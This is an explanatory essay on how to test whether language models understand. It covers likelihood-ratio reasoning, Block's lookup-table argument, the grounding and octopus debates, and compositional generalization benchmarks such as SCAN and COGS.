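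The internal-model and competence accounts predict nearly the same behaviour, and the competence account makes no predictions about what happens inside the system. The internal-model entry on explaining is weak because a system may use a representation that it can't describe, like the grandmaster who can't fully put a sense of a position into words.

The grounding account makes predictions about cases in which words have to be matched with things, but not about puzzles that a text describes completely. In its strongest form, as with "tickle", it makes no predictions about either.

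The experience account predicts nothing about any of the tests, as the Chinese room illustrated. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, traces the difficulty to the problem of other minds, which is that one could know for certain whether another body has a mind only by being that body.

### How much a result should count

A result supports one account over another only if the first account made that result more probable. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

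likelihood ratio = P(result | account A) ÷ P(result | account B)

Here P(result | account A) is the probability that the result would occur if account A were true. To update on the result, multiply the odds of A against B by the ratio:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however impressive the result looks.

Suppose Ana thinks the chess model keeps track of the pieces and Ben thinks it matches recent moves to patterns in its training games. They test it on 200 positions reached by random legal moves. The model passes if at least 190 of its replies are legal. They also consider testing it on 200 positions from common openings and on a second batch of 200 random positions. The numbers below are invented.

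| Test | Probability of a pass if it tracks the pieces | Probability of a pass if it matches patterns | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Common openings | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Second batch of random positions, given a pass on the first | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 |

The random positions are an informative test. If Ana starts out thinking the two accounts are equally likely, a pass moves her to odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. Ben starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and should move to 8 to 9, or 47%, so they still disagree. A failure would multiply the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22, and take Ana from 50% down to 18%.

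They would learn almost nothing from testing the common openings, because a pass is likely under both accounts. A pass would raise Ana's probability only from 50% to 50.5%. Many high benchmark scores are uninformative for the same reason. For example, GPT-4's success on published false-belief stories was about as likely if the model had memorized the stories as if it could represent beliefs.

The second batch of random positions would have been as informative as the first if Ana and Ben had run it alone. Multiplying 8 by 8 to get odds of 64 to 1, or 98%, would be wrong because the two tests are not independent. If the model matches patterns and still passed the first batch, it probably has a rule that happens to work for such positions, and that rule will work again. The second pass therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.19, bringing them to about 9.5 to 1, or 90%. A benchmark with a thousand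 items built from one template may likewise provide little more evidence than a few of them. Ana and Ben would learn more from a different kind of test, such as altering the model's internal record of where a bishop stands and checking whether its moves change to fit.

Ben may object that 0.10 is too low and that a pattern matcher would pass the random positions 70% of the time. But then a failure would support his view much less, because its ratio would be 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67, instead of 0.22. Choosing the numbers beforehand prevents him from treating a failure as strong evidence for his view and a success as no evidence against it.

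The ratio compares only the accounts that go into it, and both may be wrong. For example, the model might track the pieces for the first thirty moves and rely on patterns after that. It would then be sensible to add this as a third account with its own probabilities.

### Block's lookup-table machine

Block imagined a machine for which no conversation could give a useful likelihood ratio. Its programmers write out every exchange that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps modelled on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them, and so on.

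The machine can handle anything a person types in that hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its remarks. A larger table could cover a longer test. If Block is right, no behavioural test of fixed length can exclude such a machine in principle, and sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Block was arguing against a theory of intelligence, but the argument applies equally to the competence account of understanding.

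Block argues that whether something is intelligent, in the ordinary sense of the word, depends partly on what happens inside it. To answer the objection that he has redefined "intelligent", he gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius until people learn that he is relaying each grandmaster's moves to the other. Everyone then stops calling him a genius, without having changed what they mean by the word. Block doesn't require a machine to work as people do, and he accepts that Martians with a quite different psychology could be fully intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour doesn't count as intelligence.

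McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes even this. Suppose cognitive science produces a program that models a human mind. Engineers could then use an automatic procedure to convert it into a table of all its responses, without anyone thinking up the responses. McDermott argues that if the program had mental states, we would have no clear reason to deny them to the table, which is the same program in an optimized form. This weakens Block's verdict on the machine, because that verdict relied on the programmers having done the thinking. But it doesn't give a tester any way to tell the table from the program by talking to it.

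In practice, the size of the table rules it out. Block considers an estimate that starts from 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

That is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a fair answer to the question of what "intelligent" means, but it doesn't support the suspicion that an actual computer works this way.

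McDermott makes a more careful estimate. He limits each of the judge's turns to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and calculates about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for one turn. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, the Planck length being a unit far smaller than any particle. Even with one entry per cubic Planck length, it could not hold a table covering just the judge's first turn. Fifty exchanges would require more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries by this method (McDermott's own total is 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰).

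Actual language models have far less room. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number set during training). If the estimate holds for their example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which is larger than any model they trained, that model could store about 29 billion bits, or one five-hundredth of a bit per token. It could memorize some passages word for word, but nothing close to the whole text.

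So when a language model copes with a long and unusual conversation, we can reject the claim that it found the conversation in a table, but this doesn't refute the heuristics account. Block suggested a hybrid machine that would combine a fairly small store of conversations with a "bag of tricks" and converse as well as most people. McDermott answers that nobody has a list of tricks that would shrink the table enough, and that anyone who found one would be doing serious research in AI. The size of the table is therefore a reason to examine the tricks, because a sufficiently general one is hard to distinguish from an ability.

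### What would count as understanding inside a model

To examine the tricks, researchers need to know what to look for. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is by Beckmann and Queloz, the philosophers who later traced the concept of understanding to the need to decide whom to rely on. The paper starts from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects connect, and distinguishes three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

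Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. A text may mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name, in another language, or as San Francisco's most famous landmark. A model has this kind of understanding if all these mentions activate the same internal feature, little else activates it strongly, and the feature affects what the model writes next.

State-of-the-world understanding connects features through facts that happen to be true, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It also includes tracking changes, as when a character in a story moves an object from one room to another.

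Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that accounts for them all. For example, a network might store thousands of sums separately, or it might learn a compact procedure that produces them. Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking", in which a network that has long seemed only to memorize its training examples suddenly starts getting new ones right.

These kinds of understanding challenge different rival accounts. A shared feature for the bridge would count against the view that a model only tallies which words follow which. A stored link between Curie and physics is weaker evidence, because a supporter of the memorization account can call it a memorized fact in a tidier form. It is stronger evidence if the model can use the link in ways that don't appear in its training text. Only principled understanding conflicts directly with the heuristics account, and only if the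 rule holds in cases where the narrow rules would fail.

Beckmann and Queloz also expect one model to contain several mechanisms at once. It may recite one answer, guess another from a shallow correlation and work out a third. They recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task rather than how to classify language models as a whole. If they are right, an experiment on addition is little evidence about chess, and finding out whether a model understands medicine requires testing it on medicine.

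Many researchers use the simpler criterion of whether a language model has a world model. Andrew Ng, for instance, took an experiment on the board game Othello as evidence that language models build world models and that "to some extent, they do understand the world". Gupta and Pruthi object that this criterion is too narrow. They take a world model to be an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and present three cases in which someone could have such a representation and still not understand.

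The first case, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a network of spring-loaded dominoes that works as a computer and tests whether a number is prime. When someone feeds in 641, the domino that would fall if the network found a divisor never falls. A system that tracks every domino can predict this, but its only explanation is that the neighbouring dominoes never fell either. The explanation that matters is that 641 is prime, and primality isn't a state of any domino.

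Their second case is mathematical proof. Don Zagier proved in one sentence that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (13, for example, is 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can check each step and still not see why anyone would have thought of the proof. The last case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. A student may picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi follow the philosopher Karl Popper in saying that this student doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

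Supporters of the world-model account could reply that a world model can contain abstractions such as primality or Bohr's problem, as well as dominoes and electrons. Gupta and Pruthi answer that no result could refute the account if supporters can add any abstraction whenever it fails to explain something. A reviewer of their conference paper called this circular, saying that they had defined world models narrowly and then criticized the models for being narrow. They replied that they had used the same level of abstraction as earlier research, and that a theory with no fixed level is too vague to test.

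The reviewer has a point, because the danger comes from adding the abstraction after the fact. A supporter who says in advance that a system represents primality makes a claim that could prove false. Such a system should be able to predict, without simulating any dominoes, that 643 will give the same result as 641, and that a network of water pipes built to test for primes would give that result too. A system that only tracks dominoes would have to run the whole simulation for 643 and could not predict anything about the pipes. Gupta and Pruthi's cases therefore don't refute the internal-model account, but they show that "it has a world model" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies what the model represents and what it should enable the system to do. Gupta and Pruthi don't deny that AI systems can understand.

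### Designing the test

Researchers should write down their predictions before they run a test, preferably with probabilities, and get someone who holds a rival account to do the same. They should also specify what score counts as a pass and which later objections they would accept. If the rivals give similar probabilities, the test isn't worth running to choose between their accounts.

The test items should be new, and their author should ideally not know what the experimenters hope to find. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by Kosinski (2024) in which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty false-belief stories from scratch. A newly worded item may still follow an old pattern that gives away the answer, so Millière and Buckner also recommend carefully controlled conditions that rule out superficial cues as an explanation of success.

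People should take the same test as the model, under the same conditions. Otherwise, researchers can easily end up comparing the model with an ideal person who never gets bored or misreads a question. Block noted that a machine built to converse perfectly would far outdo most humans, whose attention wanders. Human scores also help detect contamination. If a model does worse on new items than on published ones but people do equally well on both, the model's lower score is probably not just due to the new items being harder.

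Finally, the test should avoid demands unrelated to the ability in question. Developmental psychologists learned this from children, who can fail a task because they misunderstood the question or had to remember too much. At six to nine months, infants look toward objects that someone names, long before they can name anything themselves, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply this idea to language models and distinguish such demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas putting the same sums in a story about shopping also requires understanding the story.

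Hu and Frank gave 13 openly available base models the same tasks in more and less demanding forms. To test grammar, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more correct or checked which one it gave a higher probability. For reasoning problems, the model either wrote out an answer or chose between given answers. The less demanding form generally produced better results, and the advantage tended to be greater for smaller models. The effect of size on this advantage was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar (only just, for grammar), but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

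A small model that fails a direct question may therefore still have the knowledge the question was meant to test. Hu and Frank's largest model had 70 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, so their figures don't apply to the best models of 2026. Those models have much less trouble with plainly worded questions. Other demands, such as keeping track of a long list of instructions, can cause the same problem.

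Removing demands can also make a test too easy. A model that picks the right answer from two options may have noticed only that the other one looked odd, and Hu and Frank acknowledge that the choice of options can introduce misleading cues. In a study they mention by West and colleagues, models did better at producing answers than at choosing among them, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be tempting. If a model passes one form of a test and fails the other, researchers should report both results, then vary one demand at a time until they find the one that changes the result.

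## Testing whether text alone can teach meaning

The grounding account predicts failures where words have to be matched with things. Its best-known argument builds on what Harnad (1990) called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. A language model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) renames the puzzle because neural networks compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols.

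### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply the puzzle to language models with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

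Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in response to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help. The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to the communicative intents that people use it for, which are what they want to convey or achieve. These intents concern things outside language.
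2. A language model learns only from form, such as marks on a page.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out the relation in step 1.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning. And since people constantly find new things to talk about, its use of language will eventually diverge from that of someone who has learned it.

Step 1 defines meaning, so no experiment can refute it. Someone who thinks that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words can accept every fact about the octopus and still reject this step. Step 3 and the forecast in step 4 imply that a system trained on text will fail at certain tasks, and Bender and Koller give examples. The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A model trained on Java code without seeing what the programs output could not run a program. A model trained on text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing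 to connect the two, could not answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Bender and Koller do not always separate the definition from the forecast. By 2020, programs could translate between two languages after training on separate texts in each. Bender and Koller granted that if these programs became as accurate as ones trained on translated sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That inference is consistent with step 1, but it means that successful translation can't count as evidence against their conclusion. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, A might never notice the switch, because by 2023 language models were giving plausible answers about coconut catapults. This version relies only on step 1 and includes no prediction of failure.

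The phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, is ambiguous in a similar way. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, explain it as the charge that a model mimics language without grasping it, like a parrot that repeats "sword" without having seen or held one. If the charge is only that the model has never encountered a sword, it repeats step 2. Gomes and Shyam reply that people also gain most of their knowledge from earlier knowledge, much of it written down, rather than from direct acquaintance with things. But the phrase also suggests that the model has no internal structure for concepts. In that case, a change to one word should not affect how the model handles related words, which researchers can test.

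### What an ideal learner could recover from text

Step 3 is a claim about information, so mathematics can help test it. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied what a perfect learner with unlimited text could work out. Text contains indirect clues to meaning, such as assertions in computer code that two expressions have the same value. An English example is "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". Merrill and colleagues therefore let their learner check, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner has to turn each expression into an internal code. It succeeds if a second program, which can't make these checks, can always determine from two codes whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

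They proved that this is possible for any language that is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal in value to the target, and uses that string's position in the list as the target's code. In arithmetic, "2+2" and "3+1" get the same code because the search stops at the same string for both. The search always ends because every expression is equal to itself.

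They also proved that it can be impossible when an expression's value depends on its context. Their example is a family of short programs that check whether a number n is less than M, a fixed and possibly infinite number that the learner doesn't know. The learner has to find out whether "n < M" always has the same value as "True". Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000, and the answer was "same" every time. That would happen if M were infinite, but also if M were 1,001, in which case the two expressions differ when n is 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M would give the same answers as an infinite one.

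This supports step 3 less than it may seem to. A learner who ran these programs would see the same answers and face the same problem, so the obstacle is that the evidence is finite, whether or not it is text. Merrill and colleagues also count a single error as failure. They note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. The values in their languages depend only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of an English sentence often depends on the state of the world. They expect this to make English harder, but say they have proved nothing about natural languages.

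Actual networks show a similar contrast. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports training small language models on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language, without telling them the values. The models could still evaluate and compare expressions consistently. When the researchers removed the transparency and kept everything else the same, performance dropped substantially. Form alone can therefore teach some semantic relations, but how much it teaches depends on the language, and English, with its pronouns and words like "here", is far from transparent.

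### Two replies about what meaning requires

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject step 1. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, although no such machine could exist. Even with concrete things, they argue, reference doesn't determine meaning. If a country issued postage stamps made of glass, or stamps that exist only online, people would recognise them as stamps because they know that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, which they favour, a concept's meaning comes mainly from such relations to other concepts. Reference is a further aspect of meaning, which only some concepts have.

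They argue that a model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from records of the moon's movements. They concede that the octopus is missing part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. But the word "water" still had a meaning when people didn't know that water is H₂O.

Millière and Buckner point out that in Block's version of the theory, a concept's role includes its links to perception and action, which a text-only model does not straightforwardly have. Another difficulty is that many different networks of concepts are internally consistent, just as an unlabelled map might fit several islands. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that something outside the network must connect it to our world.

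Much of the disagreement between these two pairs of researchers is about the word "meaning". They agree that the octopus knows a good deal about how "coconut" relates to other words but couldn't find a coconut. Two factual questions remain: how much of a concept's role text can teach, and how much more a system needs before it can match the word with the thing.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning requires a connection to the world, but argue that models trained on text can have one. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: connecting a word to a thing in the world, to a sensory or motor representation, to other words, to an interpretation shared between speakers, or to a store of facts. Only the connection to a thing avoids the dictionary problem, because the others connect one representation to another.

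Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for this connection. An internal state must carry information about the thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The information can come indirectly, as it does for people who know of enriched uranium only from reading. For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. If this training rewards factual accuracy, it keeps the states that help the model give true answers. In a 2026 post, they add that predicting text may sometimes be enough, for example when a network trained on board-game moves has to track the board. They don't claim that a model with such states understands language.

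One weakness is that human raters reward what they *believe* to be true, so their ratings may select states that track their opinions. Rewards based on running a program or checking a measurement would avoid this. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the connection that matters here is the one to things, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Experiments can show whether a model's states follow the facts or the raters' opinions where the two differ, but not whether a history of selection is what makes a state refer to something.

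### Directions, colours and pictures

Patel and Pavlick (2022) investigated how much a text-trained model needs, beyond its training, to apply the words it has learned. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the experiment, Patel and Pavlick built small grid worlds out of text characters, in which the position of one special character showed the meaning of a word such as "left" or "northeast". They gave the models labelled examples for only a few of these words, then tested the models on new grids and on related words that had not appeared in the examples. Only the largest model, GPT-3, could generalise in this way, and its errors were understandable. It could still generalise when Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds.

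The rotation matters because a model that had only learned where "left" usually is on a page would have answered wrongly. To succeed, a model must have learned how the directions relate to one another and use the examples to work out which way they now point. Patel and Pavlick also gave models some colour names with their RGB codes (three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue) and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well again, but this is weaker evidence because many web tables list colour names with their codes. This objection applies less to a study by Abdou and colleagues (2021), which compared models' internal representations of colour words with a colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people, and found a similar arrangement.

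Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) made a broader comparison between 12 language models trained only on text and 14 vision models trained only on images. They could translate between the two kinds of representation with some precision using only a linear mapping, which can stretch and rotate a space but not bend it. The match was better for larger models. Merullo and colleagues (2023) used such a mapping to feed a vision model's output into a language model, which often described the pictures accurately.

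Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that similar structure is not enough for reference, since one can find a mapping between almost any two sets of things. That is a good reason not to conclude that text-trained models' words refer. But it doesn't explain why the captions were accurate, because a mapping with no basis in shared structure would produce wrong descriptions of new pictures.

In these experiments, researchers supplied a link between words and things through labelled grids, colour codes or a mapping trained on pictures. The results therefore don't refute the claim that text alone never makes the link, but they are evidence against the idea that a text-trained system would have to learn the whole connection from scratch. An octopus that had learned as much as GPT-3 could probably find the coconut after someone had shown it a few other objects and named them. Bender and Koller allowed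 that models might learn "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection of the actual meaning", and these experiments suggest that the reflection is more useful than their octopus story implies.

### Comparisons with human sensory judgements

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in what text can teach. They compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using existing sets of human ratings, one of them from 829 people. In such studies, people rate how strongly they associate a word with, for example, an emotion, a smell or a hand movement, and researchers give a model the same instructions. The models resembled people on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, and much less on those that do. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual dimensions,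 although such models often differ from text-only ones in other ways.

The grounding account predicts this pattern, which would be unexpected if text contained everything. But the pattern doesn't show that a model needs senses to close the gap. People rarely write down how things feel or smell when everyone already knows, so the training text may leave out much of what the ratings measure. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings, without any sensory input. The added ratings may have worked like the labelled grids, or they may only have taught the model how people use the rating scale. Researchers could find out by checking whether the retrained model also does better on other questions about touch and movement.

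In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), researchers repeated two psychological experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts, but had 21 models answer in their own words. They found a large and consistent gap between people and models in how the answers tied these concepts to experience. But they also found evidence that two models had internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life. So a model may have learned that people associate a concept with a feeling and still not mention the feeling when it describes the concept.

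A difference between language models and people matters to the grounding account only if human understanding depends on the senses, which is a question for psychology. Trott reviews the evidence in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*. After reading "He hammered the nail into the wall", people who are shown a picture of a nail confirm faster that the sentence mentioned it if the pictured nail is horizontal than if it is vertical. They evidently imagine the scene, but this doesn't show that they have to do so to understand the sentence.

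Studies of people whose brain systems for perception or movement are damaged or busy come closer to showing that people need those systems to understand words. In one, patients with damage that affected movement were less accurate with action verbs, while patients with damage that affected vision were less accurate with nouns for visible things. In another, tapping their hands made it harder for people to remember words for arm actions, and tapping their feet made it harder to remember words for leg actions. These results suggest that the systems help people process words. But the first study asked patients only to tell real words from made-up ones, and the second tested memory, so neither shows that people would lose the meaning of "kick" without those systems.

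### What images and robot bodies change

Many current models learn from images as well as text, so step 2 of the octopus argument is false of them. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained purely to predict text, and they say that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with perceptual data, to the extent that the data reflect what people intend to communicate. If a model trained on captioned photographs can count the jumping dogs, it has passed one of their own tests in a way their argument allows. *Language writ large* emphasises that language models completely lack the sensorimotor connection people have, but it gives no reason to deny that a model with cameras and limbs could acquire it.

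Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images are either necessary or sufficient for a model to learn meaning. They imagine recording everything that millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and training a network to predict how the recordings continue. The network's words would have rich links to sights and movements, but like a text-trained model, it would still learn only from records of other people's contact with the world. The objection that text is second-hand therefore applies to these recordings too.

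They find some recent robots more interesting. Attaching a language model to a robot changes little if a separate program controls the robot's movements. But Google's Gemini Robotics and the models of the company Physical Intelligence learn from images, language, the robot's own position and its actions together, so training can select internal states because they help the robot succeed at a task.

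Some sceptics may say that even a robot's sensors are not enough. Bender and Koller emphasise joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. They cite an experiment in which toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned an object's name from someone who was looking at the object with them, but not from someone who spoke behind a screen. This is evidence about how children learn, and machines might learn differently. To make a prediction about machines, a sceptic would have to name a task that a robot trained without joint attention will fail, such as working out which of several unfamiliar tools a speaker has just named. A sceptic who expects no such failure, but thinks "tickle" would be an empty word even for a robot with sensitive skin, is relying on the experience account instead.

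## Testing new combinations of familiar parts

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks could not explain it. They imagined someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book and masters "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. They may not know what "deciduous conifer" means, but the argument concerns only how people combine the words they do know.

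Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts, so a mind that can think that Jerry loves Paul already has everything it needs to think that Paul loves Jerry. The networks of the 1980s learned associations between patterns, and nothing in their design guaranteed that a network that learned one arrangement could handle the other. Millière and Buckner describe a dilemma in which neural networks either fail to be systematic or succeed only by implementing a traditional symbol system. Deciding whether a successful network "merely implements" symbols requires examining its internal workings. But the claim that networks will fail is a prediction about behaviour, and researchers can test it by training a network on some arrangements and testing it on others.

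Researchers can't easily test a chatbot on new combinations of familiar words, because its training text contains almost every ordinary arrangement of ordinary words. Most controlled tests therefore use small networks trained from scratch on artificial data.

### One item from training to test

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). A network reads a command in simplified English and must write out the matching sequence of actions. The language has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. In the hardest version, the training data includes "jump" many times but only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear in all their combinations.

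| Stage | Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | jump | JUMP |
| Training | run twice | RUN RUN |
| Training | run opposite left | LTURN LTURN RUN |
| Training | walk opposite left and run twice | LTURN LTURN WALK RUN RUN |
| Test | jump opposite left and run twice | LTURN LTURN JUMP RUN RUN |

To pass, the network only has to put JUMP where WALK stood. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks that were standard before the transformer, and the best got 1.2% of the "jump" commands right. But when they held out a random fifth of all commands instead, the best network got 99.8% right. Even a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right.

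The random test counts against the memorization account, because the network produced thousands of action sequences for commands it had never seen. The "jump" test counts against the idea that it had learned a rule such as "do whatever comes before 'twice' two times". We would expect both results if the network relied on heuristics. Lake and Baroni also added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. The network scored 38% on the remaining ones when they added 8, 78% when they added 16, and 88% when they added 32. Supporters of the heuristics account can also cite this result, because a network that had learned the rule should have needed very few examples.

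Even the networks' successes looked odd. Lake and Baroni ran the same test on "turn left" as on "jump", and the networks reached about 90%, probably because LTURN, the action for "turn left", also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". In the run they examined, the network correctly followed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

The "jump" test is arguably unfair. People know that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, but the network was trained on "jump" only in isolation, which gives it little basis for grouping the word with other verbs. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied to Lake and Baroni that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. A follow-up by Loula and colleagues, summarized in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), avoided the problem by testing new combinations of words that were already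 familiar from training, such as "jump around right". The networks did better in some cases, but Loula and colleagues still concluded that they did not learn to combine words by rule.

### New words and new structures

Commands to jump and run use only a small part of English grammar. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) had networks translate a wider range of sentences into logical formulas. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that there is a cat and it did the smiling. Their test contains 21 kinds of new combination, which fall into two groups.

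In lexical generalization, a known word appears in a known structure where it has never appeared before. The network might see "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence during training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and then have to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". Children can do this by 20 months. In structural generalization, the structure itself is new. In the training data, phrases like "on the plate" describe only the object of a sentence ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), but the test includes sentences where they describe the subject ("The cake on the table burned").

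Kim and Linzen's networks got 96% to 99% right on ordinary test sentences but only 16% to 35% on the new combinations, with scores near zero on all three structural kinds. Later transformers became almost perfect at lexical generalization but, according to Millière and Buckner, still failed almost completely at structural generalization. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) dismisses the lexical kind as "smart template filling". If that is right, results on 18 of the 21 kinds in COGS can't help us decide between the heuristics account and its rivals, because a model could pass them by using stored templates with a slot for any noun. A later benchmark, SLOG, adds 17 more structural kinds, as *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) explains.

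Before counting the zeros as evidence for heuristics, though, we need to know whether the sentences or the answer format caused them. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) found in *ReCOGS* that the format caused much of the trouble. COGS numbers each variable by the position of its word in the sentence and marks an answer wrong if any number is off, although the numbers have nothing to do with the meaning. In the training data, descriptions such as "on the plate" come late in the sentence, so they always go with high numbers. A network that has learned this pattern can't write the low numbers needed when such a description belongs to the subject.

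Wu and colleagues weakened the link without changing what the formulas mean. They moved some objects to the front of their sentences and inserted "um" into others, which raised a transformer's score on described subjects from 0% to 20.5%. Removing redundant symbols from the formulas was enough to raise the transformer's score on one lexical kind from 62% to 81%.

Their largest improvement is less convincing. When they added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to the training data, the transformer's score on the original test rose to 24.7%, and to 82.7% if the formulas used the same label for these phrases as for "on the plate". But these phrases describe subjects as well as objects, so the network had now seen subjects with descriptions attached during training. Much of the remaining task was to put a familiar kind of phrase into a familiar slot, which is closer to lexical generalization.

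Artifacts can raise scores too. Other researchers had rewritten the COGS formulas without variables, and models did much better on them. Wu and colleagues point out that in this format "A zebra needs to walk" becomes "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", where the second zebra could be a different one. The new format had removed one of the hard parts of the task, keeping track of who is who.

In the corrected benchmark, ReCOGS, any consistent choice of variable numbers counts as right. Scores on described subjects are now above zero but still low, at 4.5% for the transformer and 13.4% for an older recurrent network. A supporter of the internal-model account can reply that the training data partly explain these scores. Some languages do treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner that has seen only described objects could reasonably conclude that subjects don't take descriptions. More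 recently, *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports a system that scores 100% on all 18 lexical kinds in COGS and 0% on described subjects.

The corrections weaken the case that networks can't combine structures, but the remaining failures still fit the heuristics account best. These results concern small networks trained from scratch on a fragment of English. A large language model has been trained on millions of sentences whose subjects include a description, so its success on them would do little to settle this dispute.

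### Training a network to recombine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages rather than on one. In each language, the network saw a few examples and had to work out the meaning of new instructions, so it got direct practice at recombining familiar parts.

Twenty-five people worked on the same kind of problem. Each saw 14 instructions in made-up words, with the coloured circles they stood for, and then had to produce the circles for 10 new instructions. For instance, if "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, a person who learns the word for a blue circle can work out that adding "fep" after it means three blue circles. People gave the answer that the rules require 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. When the answer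 was longer than any in the examples, people were correct 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. The network also made some mistakes that people typically make, such as translating each word in order and ignoring words that change the order.

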